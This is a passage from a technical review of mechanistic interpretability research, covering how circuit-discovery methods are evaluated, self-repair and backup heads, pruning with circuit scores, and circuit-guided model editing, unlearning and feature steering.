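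Even when the circuit is known, measuring faithfulness can't replace measuring recall. Geng and colleagues compared reference circuits for ten InterpBench models with discovered circuits of the same size. For all ten models, the circuits found by EAP-IG agreed with the model's answers on new prompts at least as often as the reference circuits did. On one task, the EAP-IG circuit agreed 100% of the time, while the reference circuit, which the model was trained to implement, agreed 97.8% of the time.

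Unlike trained language models, the constructed models are tiny and each performs a single task. The IOI model has six layers of four heads, and its circuit contains a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover, but no negative or backup heads. The second training objective also discourages self-repair. If a component like A receives an activation that should change the answer, but a component like C compensates and keeps the answer the same, the transformer no longer matches the circuit and training penalises the mismatch. High recall on these models is therefore weak evidence that a search can find backups.

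The known circuits also don't reliably show which components can be deleted. Gupta and colleagues found that resampling or averaging the activations of components outside the circuit had little effect on the output, but replacing them with zeros did change it. The third objective allows an unpaired component to make a constant contribution, which remains when inputs are swapped but is lost when the component is deleted.

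### When the reference is incomplete

The main objection to hand-found references, which Conmy and colleagues raise about their own scores, is that they may leave out parts the model uses and include parts it doesn't. Their IOI reference joins every head in one group to every head in the next and adds all the connections to and from the MLP blocks, so nobody had tested many of its edges individually. For greater-than, they left out many early connections that the original circuit included, because these would have made up more than half of the reference's edges. The researchers who found the docstring circuit had proposed its edges without software to test them. On new prompts, Geng and colleagues found that the docstring reference gave the model's answer only 34% of the time, and that three of the four search methods produced circuits that did slightly better on average.

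On the docstring task, ACDC also found head 1.0, which was not among the original eight heads. The researchers who found the circuit had later added this head to improve its performance, without establishing how it fitted into the circuit. Scoring against the original list would count this correct discovery as a false positive. Heads 9.2 and 11.11 might be similar cases on IOI, but checking this would require a separate test.

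An incomplete reference makes high recall less informative than low recall. Suppose the model uses 40 heads for IOI, including the published 26. A search that returned exactly those 26 would have a recall of 100% against the reference but 65% against all 40. A search that missed half of the 26 would have missed at least 13 heads that the model uses, no matter how many others are unknown. This argument holds only if the reference heads are real parts of the mechanism. The evidence for that is good for the S-inhibition heads, whose removal greatly weakens the circuit, but poor for a backup head such as 9.0, which barely passed the minimality test. So when a circuit chosen by direct effects lacks the S-inhibition heads, that is a real omission, even if the published circuit is incomplete.

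## Predicting what happens when components are removed

A removal test measures how much performance a model loses without a particular head. Recall doesn't measure this because it only compares two lists of parts. The researcher first uses the circuit, or a score such as the direct effect, to predict the drop in performance, and records the prediction. They then remove the component from the intact model, let everything after it recompute, and compare the actual drop with the prediction.

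In the invented model, A's direct effect predicts a loss of 2.0, but removing A causes a loss of only 0.4 because the backup C takes over. The table compares several forecasts with the actual loss.

| Removed | Sum of direct effects | Sum of total effects | Circuit {A, B} | Circuit {A, B, C} | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
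| A and B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Total effects are exact for single components, but only because measuring one requires removing the component. For sets of components, they can be too high or too low. Direct effects are correct when A and C are removed together, because nothing is left to compensate. Only the circuit that includes the backup gives the correct prediction in every row.

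GPT-2 small behaves much like this on indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the heads with the largest positive direct effects, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4. When they measured direct effects again with those heads knocked out, other heads were now raising the correct name's logit. These are the circuit's backup name movers. Some of the recovery also came from the negative name movers, which now lowered the correct name's logit less than before.

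"Backup" may be a misleading name for these heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that some of them move names on ordinary text when no component has been removed. The backup heads also start moving names if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both groups seem to respond to the same signal, and the name movers, which come earlier, usually act on it first.

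### How much of the loss the model recovers

If models always compensated for the same share of a removed component's direct effect, researchers could predict the effect of removal by reducing the direct effect by that share. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for a constant share at the level of whole layers. The researchers studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time at the final token, using replacement values from 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer.

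The researchers expected that removing a layer would lower the top answer's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because the removal might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less. To find out why, they compared every later layer's direct effect before and after the removal. In their examples, a single later attention layer contributed substantially more after the removal, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less.

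In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The recovery was fairly regular, and at layer 23 of 32 a linear fit to the direct effect explained 92% of the variation. We could therefore reasonably predict that removing a middle layer with a direct effect of 2.0 would lower the logit by about 0.6. The same 70% reduction would give wrong predictions for early layers, which had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

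Wang and colleagues suggested that backups might come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model also has backups but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda looked at single heads on ordinary text, where a fixed discount works much less well. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

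For A in the invented model, this is −0.4 − (−2.0) = 1.6. They ablated heads one at a time in several model families, mostly on a million tokens of text, and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. On average, the models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers.

Repair varied widely between tokens, which the averages did not show. In Pythia-410M, the loss from removing a head could be barely repaired on one token and more than fully repaired on another, so that removing the head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relationship with the loss. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit discovery can tolerate much of this variation because it only has to separate important heads from unimportant ones. Predicting the effect of pruning can tolerate less, because the prediction has to get the size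 of the loss right.

### Normalisation and erasure

Part of the recovery requires no response from any later head or MLP block. Removing a head usually makes the final stream smaller, so the normalisation before the logits enlarges everything that remains. If S is the size of the stream before the removal and S′ the size after it, then with all other components frozen:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

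Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss. Rescaling usually has a smaller effect on a logit difference. If the difference is 3.56, the same rescaling adds back only 0.07. Anyone forecasting self-repair therefore has to specify whether they mean the logit or the logit difference.

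The result also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the residual stream shrank on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30% of the effect to normalisation, but they describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. They regard the figure as a rough indication that the mechanism matters.

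The other mechanism they describe is anti-erasure. Suppose A writes 3.6 and a later neuron responds to A by writing −1.6. Removing A also removes the neuron's −1.6, so the loss is 2.0 instead of 3.6. By the formula above, this is 1.6 of self-repair, the same as in the invented model, although no backup has taken over. With the constant 0.5 included, both models start at a logit difference of 2.5, but removing A leaves the one with a backup at 2.1 and the one with an opposing neuron at 0.5.

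A few neurons often provide much of the compensation for a removed head. In Llama-7B, where each MLP block has 11,008 neurons, the single most helpful neuron in the final block restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons helped most varied with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. This compensation would be hard to capture by adding a short, fixed list of neurons to a circuit.

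### Compensation as a fixed opposing influence

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. They propose that later parts of the model counteract a component in proportion to its signal even before it is removed, and that removing it weakens this counteraction, which looks like repair.

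An ordinary ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it compares only two states, with the component and without it. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps. They gave four instruction-tuned models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) pairs of true and false statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They set the core's activation according to a dose λ:

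activation = midpoint of the pair + λ × half the gap between this prompt and its partner

If a core neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 2. For the true statement, λ = 1 leaves the activation at 3, λ = 0 puts it at 2, and λ = −1 swaps in the false statement's value of 1. At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later unit supported the right verdict. The units were single neurons or single output directions of heads and MLP blocks. Their proposed law is a straight line:

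contribution of the unit = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of a unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. Units with a negative slope are counterweights, and units with a positive slope are relays. For example, a counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes −1.0 in the intact model, 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 2.0 at a dose of −1. It goes from opposing the answer to supporting it without any threshold at which it switches on.

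Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. These slopes show that the units respond to the core, but not that the response is linear. The evidence for linearity comes from fitting each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then testing it at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the unit's range, and the lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

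Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ahmad and colleagues measured the difference between the logits for "true" and "false", which rescaling affects less than a single large logit. They also swapped a neuron's value, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head usually does.

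The law would let researchers predict some compensation by changing a component's signal slightly, measuring the slopes of later units, and estimating their response to a larger change. The weights can help researchers choose which units to measure. The alignment between the core's output and what a later unit reads correlated with the size of that unit's slope (0.55 to 0.82 across the four models), though it did not indicate the slope's sign. A circuit search can also find a counterweight more easily than an idle backup like C, because the counterweight is already active in the intact model.

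The law may also explain some of the noise in earlier results, because the same ablation can be a different dose on different prompts. Setting the example neuron to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which more than reverses its signal, and a dose of +2 for the false statement, which doubles the signal.

Both doses lie outside the range where the law held. Ahmad and colleagues claim it only for doses between −1 and 1, and the response levelled off below −1. Pruning sets outputs to zero, so the linear law may not apply to the removals an engineer has in mind. Pruning also removes many signals at once. In models with two core neurons, changing both at a low dose moved later units by more than the sum of the separate changes. Apart from IOI, the evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and the researchers had picked units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth.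 We therefore can't infer from the 52 counterweights how common counterweights are in general.

### Cutting edges and deleting components

Edge Pruning and similar searches return a set of edges, so a natural check is to remove one edge at a time from both the circuit and the model and compare their losses. This is the single-edge version of the test used to compute the incompleteness score.

A circuit can match the model when single edges are cut and still mispredict what happens when a whole component is removed. In the invented model, suppose we cut only the edge from A to the output. C still receives A's normal signal, so it stays inactive, and both the model and the circuit {A, B} lose 2.0. Deleting A also cuts its edge to C, so C becomes active and the model loses only 0.4. An edge-by-edge comparison could therefore make {A, B} look reliable to someone who plans to delete heads.

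Removing edges from an isolated circuit is a different test from removing them from the intact model. Bhaskar and colleagues found a 1,041-edge circuit in CodeLlama-13B for prompts that give instructions and a 1,464-edge circuit for prompts that give worked examples. The two share 653 edges. Keeping only the shared edges reduced accuracy from 79.25% to 72.5% on the instruction prompts and from 87.25% to 68.25% on the prompts with examples. The first drop is the effect of removing 388 edges while nearly 3.9 million others carry corrupted values. Removing the same 388 from the intact model, where those other edges carry their normal signals, might have quite a different effect.

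### Removing one task's circuit and testing another

An engineer who prunes a circuit to disable one behaviour also needs to predict what will happen to the others. Li and Subramani compared how much accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed with how much it loses when another task's circuit is removed. They call the difference the specificity gap.

In one study, researchers identified the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 examples per task, then kept the units that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They set these units to zero and tested the model on 200 new examples. The gaps, averaged over six tasks and five models, depended heavily on the size of the units.

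| Units in the circuit | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The component circuits were not specific to their tasks, largely because they shared many components. With EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. EAP-IG's circuits for the two Gemma 2 models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Deleting so many MLP blocks would probably impair performance on any task.

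When Li and Subramani ablated only the components in one task's circuit that were missing from another's, they generally harmed other tasks about as much as the intended one. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when they ablated components from its circuit, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

The neuron circuits were much better at predicting which task would lose accuracy, except on IOI, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. The neuron circuits contained only MLP neurons, but much of the known mechanism for IOI is in attention heads, so the choice of units may explain this failure rather than the search method. Neuron circuits also describe individual examples poorly. With EAP-IG, typically only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a single example were also in the task's circuit, compared with 88.6% for components.

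### Training the model to have a smaller circuit

In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) retrains the model so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. In each round, the method ranks the edges with a version of EAP-IG and cuts the weakest, at first 30% of those remaining. It then trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining edges. It keeps the cut only if task accuracy falls by no more than five percentage points and the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, it restores the previous state and tries a smaller cut.

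The tests covered four tasks and eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The resulting circuits were smaller than EAP-IG's circuits for the unaltered model in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Senthil Kumar then cut all of a circuit's edges and left the rest of the retrained model running. The table gives median accuracies.

| Task | Nothing removed | Circuit removed | Same number of random edges removed |
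|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Docstring | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

On IOI, where guessing scores 0.50, removing the circuit almost completely destroyed the behaviour. The effect of removing only part of a circuit was harder to predict from single edges. Depending on the task, a median of 2.5% to 15% of edges lowered accuracy by at least five points when removed alone. Senthil Kumar also removed pairs of edges in 48 runs. Every circuit, including those with just three edges, had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects.

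Another test checked whether the circuit follows the published account of IOI. It replaced the signal from the S-inhibition heads with their signal from a different prompt, and measured how often the answer flipped as the account predicts. The answer flipped in 0.930 of pairs for the condensed circuit, 0.735 for a circuit of similar accuracy from the unaltered GPT-2 small, and 0.645 for the full unaltered model.

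These figures come from swapping signals, so they don't measure how well a circuit predicts the effect of removing a component. They also don't show that the condensed circuit is a better guide to the original model, since the circuit matches the published account in 0.930 of pairs and the model does so in only 0.645. Swapping the heads' own outputs at the name movers instead gave scores between 0.985 and 0.995 for all three, so the difference lies in the earlier step.

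Retraining also changes what there is to predict. The condensed IOI circuit contains 24 heads, 17 of them from the published circuit, and omits three of the eight backup name movers. Senthil Kumar suggests that backups receive little weight because the rankings come from a model whose name movers are still working. Someone willing to deploy the retrained model can feasibly test many more removals because its circuit is smaller. However, retraining raised perplexity on a separate set of Wikipedia text by a median of 9%.

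### Pruning with circuit scores

Seth and colleagues tested circuit scores on a pruning task. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose intact version scores 75.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They ranked the model's components with different methods and set the lowest-ranked 30% of attention heads and MLP blocks to zero.

The comparison included five circuit methods, three standard pruning scores and a random choice. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that adapts the path between the corrupted and clean prompts to the model. IBCircuit and CD-T are the library's two methods that need only clean prompts. Among the standard scores, Taylor uses gradients to estimate how much removing a component would change the loss, magnitude uses the size of the weights, and Wanda combines the weights with the size of their inputs. Retention is accuracy after pruning divided by accuracy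 before.

| Method | Type | Accuracy retained | Perplexity (11.05 before pruning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Standard | 102.7% | 93.6 |
| IBCircuit | Circuit | 98.6% | 156.2 |
| EAP-GP | Circuit | 92.7% | 56.0 |
| EAP | Circuit | 86.6% | 90.0 |
| EAP-IG | Circuit | 57.1% | 35.5 |
| Random | Baseline | 51.9% | about 340,000 |
| CD-T | Circuit | 50.2% | 1,406.6 |
| Magnitude | Standard | 50.1% | 3,335.1 |
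| Wanda | Standard | 50.1% | about 13,000 |

The best circuit method came close to Taylor but did not beat it, and the worst did no better than random pruning. EAP-IG's result is surprising because the method does well in many tests of faithfulness. After pruning, its model retained 57.1% of an accuracy of 75.5%, or about 43%, which is below chance for yes-or-no questions. Yet this model had the lowest perplexity of any pruned model, so EAP-IG's ranking preserved general language ability better than the task it was meant to preserve.

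Faithfulness was a poor guide to these results, and an engineer could not have relied on it to choose a ranking. Across ten methods, circuits that scored higher on faithfulness when activations outside the circuit were replaced with corrupted ones tended to retain less accuracy after pruning, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This result comes from one model, one task and one random seed. Seth and colleagues report that the correlation changes sign on other tasks, so the result does not show that faithful circuits generally prune worse.

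The difference between corrupted values and zeros is one likely reason. On a jailbreak-detection task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a circuit recovered 85% of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests when the components outside it were set to corrupted values. When those components were set to zero, the same circuit favoured complying with harmful requests. Results from quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, are consistent with this explanation. Across only nine methods, faithfulness measured by ablation correlated with the accuracy retained (0.73), while faithfulness measured with corrupted activations had no clear relationship with it (0.23).

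The ranking may also be unreliable near the bottom. A small circuit depends on the highest-scoring parts, but pruning 30% of a model depends on telling harmless low-scoring parts from useful ones. In Hanna and colleagues' comparison in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG ranked edges better than EAP only near the top. This is consistent with EAP's better pruning result, although the models, tasks and units differ.

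None of the five circuit methods ranked components by direct effects alone, so the experiment didn't test how such a ranking would compare. It does show that including indirect effects isn't enough to make a ranking safe for pruning. An engineer can avoid relying on the ranking by pruning a copy of the model and measuring its accuracy on the task and on other tasks it should still perform.

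## Predicting what happens when the model is edited

Pruning removes a component's output, whereas editing changes some of the model's weights so that the edited components still run but produce different outputs. People edit models to correct outdated facts or to make them forget dangerous or private material (unlearning). The effects of editing are harder to predict than those of pruning because the same weights are used for many prompts and the old answer may still be stored elsewhere in the model.

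Suppose a model's early layers look up an athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream at the athlete's name. One head copies the sport to the end of a sentence the model must complete, and another copies it when the question is multiple-choice. Training the first head to write "golf" instead of "basketball" changes the sentence completion but not the multiple-choice answer. Training the lookup layers to write "golf" changes both. A circuit found from the sentence alone would contain the first head but not the second. If the circuit included only components with direct effects on the output, it would also leave out the lookup layers.

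### Outcomes to predict

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, score edits in three ways. The rewrite score measures success on the edited prompt:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer. If an edit that moves a Spanish university to Sweden raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.90. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to rewordings of the prompt.

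The neighbourhood score checks that the edit doesn't spread to similar subjects, such as Marseille after an edit about Paris:

neighbourhood score = 1 − |p_after − p_before| / largest possible change

If the new answer's probability for Marseille rises from 0.02 to 0.10, the largest possible change is 0.98 and the score is 0.92.

A fourth outcome is whether the edit persists after further training. To measure this, researchers retrain an edited model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget and test whether it also recovers the others.

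### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Researchers who edit models have often assumed that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. ROME, a widely used editing method, rewrites one matrix in a single MLP block, which its designers chose with the help of causal tracing. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP blocks and measures their total effect, which is how much of the right answer's probability returns.

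Hase and colleagues used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to test whether a fact is easier to edit at a layer where its tracing effect is large. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, which measure editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

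ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. This left little variation for tracing effects to explain, and much of the 94.7% explained by the choice of layer probably reflects that one bad layer. But the results were similar with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing effects to explain, yet they added at most 3.2 percentage points. They helped most on an artificial task that copies the set-up of causal tracing, where the edited model has to give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name.

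Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information accumulated in other layers. A component can therefore carry a fact without being the best place to change it. The study compared layers rather than wider and narrower circuits, and it tested only short factual prompts on two models with at most 6 billion parameters.

### Editing the parts that look up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the value of localisation depends on what researchers localise. They edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B using CounterFact, the main set of facts in Hase and colleagues' study, and a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football.

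Some of the edits went to the components with the largest effects on the output. The researchers found these with causal tracing and with attribution patching, a gradient estimate similar to EAP. Other edits went to the MLP blocks that look up the fact, which the researchers located differently for each dataset:

- For the athletes, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the sport from the model's activations after each layer. Accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other models, so they edited the MLP blocks there.
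- CounterFact's answers are too varied for such probes. The researchers instead used path patching to find the heads and MLP blocks that directly affect the logit difference, which they take to be the parts that extract the fact. They then patched the paths from MLP blocks into these extraction parts, and edited the blocks with the largest effects.

In terms of the invented model, the second procedure finds A, traces back to B, and edits B.

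The researchers trained the same number of weights in both kinds of edit. The fine-tuning rewarded the model for giving the new answer while preserving other facts and its predictions of ordinary text. As controls, they also trained the whole model, all the MLP blocks, and random components with the same number of weights as the two edits.

The edits worked about equally well on the prompts used for training, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that success on such prompts has little to do with where the fact is stored. On multiple-choice questions, however, lookup edits produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits placed by causal tracing or spread over the whole model when the researchers changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes. The advantage was small when they changed every player of one sport to golf.

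In another test, the researchers made models forget who plays basketball without supplying a new answer. The table gives accuracy after the edit. A successful edit gives low values in the first two columns and high values in the other two. MMLU is an exam-style test of general knowledge.

| Weights trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple-choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
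|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP blocks | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing's choice | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching's choice | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

After the attribution-patching edit, the model never gave the right sport on the original prompt but still chose it on 76.7% of multiple-choice questions. Training the whole model instead reduced this to 19.6%, so much of the lookup edit's lead over the output-based edits may come simply from changing the lookup layers. Training all MLP blocks also changed those layers but did worse than training the lookup blocks alone, perhaps because changing late blocks that matter only for the original format could be enough to meet the training target.

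On CounterFact, lookup edits gave the best results on multiple-choice questions and disturbed similar facts slightly less than other edits did. They also did best on rewordings, except when the researchers edited 64 facts in four batches, where editing random components worked better. Hase and colleagues had found no link between causal tracing and success on rewordings either, but their rewordings kept the sentence-completion format.

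To test whether the edits lasted, Guo and colleagues retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes whose sports had been edited, then tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits placed by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. But edits made by training the whole model, all MLP blocks or random components gave results close to those of the lookup edits, so the comparison is stronger evidence against causal tracing than for lookup.

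The other tasks didn't distinguish the methods on persistence. On CounterFact, no model regained more than 7% accuracy. When the edit changed every player of one sport to golf, every model recovered completely, because the true sport of half the players reveals the answer for the rest.

Guo and colleagues argue that output-based methods favour components that act directly on the logits. However, causal tracing and attribution patching both measure total effects, which include indirect ones, and their selections were mixed. In one CounterFact test, causal tracing selected 36.4% of the weights in the lookup blocks and 30% of those in the extraction MLP blocks, while attribution patching selected 9.1% and 60%, respectively.

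The experiment therefore compares effects on the output with effects on an intermediate step, and isn't a clean test of direct against indirect effects. A clean test would edit the extraction parts alone, the lookup parts alone, and both together, training the same number of weights each time. The researchers identified both sets of parts on CounterFact but did not train the extraction parts alone.

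### Editing facts that the model has to combine

An edited model may state a new fact correctly but fail to use it. To name the head of state of the country where Fernando Santos is a citizen, a model has to identify the country as Portugal and then name Portugal's president. If an edit changes his citizenship, this answer should change too. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-2 XL, edited with ROME, correctly answered 61.5% of direct questions about the new facts but only 12.5% of questions that took two to four steps.

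Their alternative uses EAP-IG to find a circuit from a prompt that contains the whole chain of steps, then trains small added matrices in that circuit's components on the new fact alone. They used 1,000 cases to compare this with training other parts of GPT-2 Large.

| Parts trained | Direct questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
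| All MLP blocks, nothing else | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random edges, same number as the circuit | 26.4% | 15.1% |

Zhao and colleagues compared circuits of different widths, from 100 to 4,000 edges. With 100 to 300 edges, the edited model answered about 62% of direct questions but only about 25% of four-step questions. Performance levelled off beyond about 2,000 edges. Editing a narrow circuit was enough to insert a fact, but reasoning with that fact required editing a wider one. Wider circuits also contain more components, so training can change more weights. That can't fully explain the improvement, because training the entire model did worse.

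None of these circuits was limited to direct effects. The MLP-only edit allows fewer kinds of component, but it covers every MLP block, so it isn't a small circuit. Measurements of individual heads suggest what a direct-effects criterion might leave out. Of 54 heads with noticeable effects, 14 mainly influenced the intermediate answer (such as "Portugal"), 9 mainly influenced the final answer, and 31 influenced both. The heads that mainly influenced the intermediate answer were typically earlier in the model, with a median layer of 23 compared with layer 31.

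The search had the advantage of starting from a prompt with the full chain of steps. An engineer may lack such a prompt, because someone who corrects a fact can't list every question that depends on it. The benefit of circuit editing was also smaller in a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 46.2% of multi-step questions after circuit editing and 39.0% after ROME.

An older experiment on GPT-2 seems to show the opposite. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu, 2024) found that circuits were harder to edit than their complements. The experiment trained circuits containing 5% to 50% of the model's weights to accept false statements, such as that a British Shorthair is a kind of dog. Smaller circuits were harder to edit, and the full model was the easiest.

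At 50%, a circuit and its complement are the same size, so the number of weights doesn't explain the difference between them, but at 5% the complement has 19 times as many weights. Ge and colleagues also set everything outside the circuit to zero, whereas Zhao and colleagues left the rest of the model running. The GPT-2 result is therefore evidence about how easily an isolated circuit learns a new fact, but weaker evidence about where to edit a working model.

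### Choosing what to change when a model has to forget

Unlearning has to remove one ability while preserving others, so an editor needs to know which components they share. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds one circuit for the material to forget and another for a task to retain. It uses Edge Pruning and the search in both directions that distinguishes AND gates from OR gates. A logic solver then determines which components to change.

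Suppose the unwanted answer appears if either P or Q is active, and the retained task needs both P and R. Forgetting then requires changing both P and Q. CLUE would train Q only on forgetting, but P on both forgetting and retention, because the retained task needs P. If the unwanted answer instead required both P and Q, changing Q alone would be enough. In the OR case, if the circuit contained only P or only Q, the editor would not know to change the other, and the unwanted answer would still appear.

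The researchers tested CLUE on Zephyr-7B, with hazardous biology questions as the task to forget and sentiment classification as the task to retain. The table compares CLUE with WAGLE, an earlier method for choosing which weights to change, and with fine-tuning the whole model on the same forgetting objective.

| | Wrong answers on hazardous questions | Accuracy on retained task | Average accuracy on seven other tests | Weights changed |
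|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.5% | 72.7% | 62.4% | – |
| Whole model | 68.5% | 44.6% | 38.2% | 100% |
| WAGLE | 69.8% | 78.5% | 42.6% | 90% |
| CLUE | 71.3% | 89.3% | 45.7% | 56% |

CLUE does best on every measure, but its edit is far from precise. It changes more than half of the model's weights, and accuracy on the seven unrelated tests falls by almost 17 percentage points. Performance on the retained task improves because the editing includes training on it.

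The researchers also compared circuits of different densities. Denser circuits matched the intact model more closely and led to more forgetting. This favours denser circuits, but they also let the training change more of the model, and the comparison doesn't include harm to other abilities.

### Forecasting which examples are hard to forget

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, use circuits to predict how strongly an example will resist unlearning. They first run unlearning several times to find examples that are consistently easy or hard to forget. From the original model, they extract one reference circuit for the easy examples and one for the hard ones. They then compare the circuit for any other example with both:

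difficulty = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

Here s_E is the circuit's similarity to the easy reference and s_H is its similarity to the hard one. An example with s_E = 0.8 and s_H = 0.6 has a difficulty of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33, so the model should forget it fairly easily.

The main test used profiles of invented authors. Averaged over four unlearning methods, effectiveness on a 100-point scale was 57.8 for the standard set of examples, 43.7 for a set that the score predicted would be hard, and 61.1 for one it predicted would be easy. The score therefore works better for identifying hard sets than easy ones. Choosing the reference examples also requires unlearning runs, so the score doesn't predict difficulty from circuits alone.

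Circuits for easy examples relied more on edges between early and middle MLP blocks. Circuits for hard examples relied more on deeper edges, including direct connections from MLP blocks to the logits, and reused the same edges less often. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model stores hard examples redundantly, so forgetting them requires changes in many places.

A circuit limited to direct effects would keep the output edges typical of hard examples but lose the early edges typical of easy ones. Cheng and colleagues did not compare wider and narrower circuits, so their results don't show whether such a circuit would predict difficulty as well as a wider one.

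### Feature connections and steering

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers can therefore test predictions from a circuit without retraining the model, for example by weakening one feature and seeing whether the answer changes.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, give the example of two features that are both active when a model is asked for the colour of grass. Both respond to text about green and directly promote words for green. Weakening the first changes the answer to "Red", but weakening the second does not change it. This difference is reflected in their connections to later features. The first feeds features for naming colours, and the second feeds features for hexadecimal colour codes. Weakening the second does change the answer when the question asks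 for green's hexadecimal code.

To test whether such connections help in general, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when weakened. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to have this effect. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first. Random guessing would score 0.5, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of research on features.

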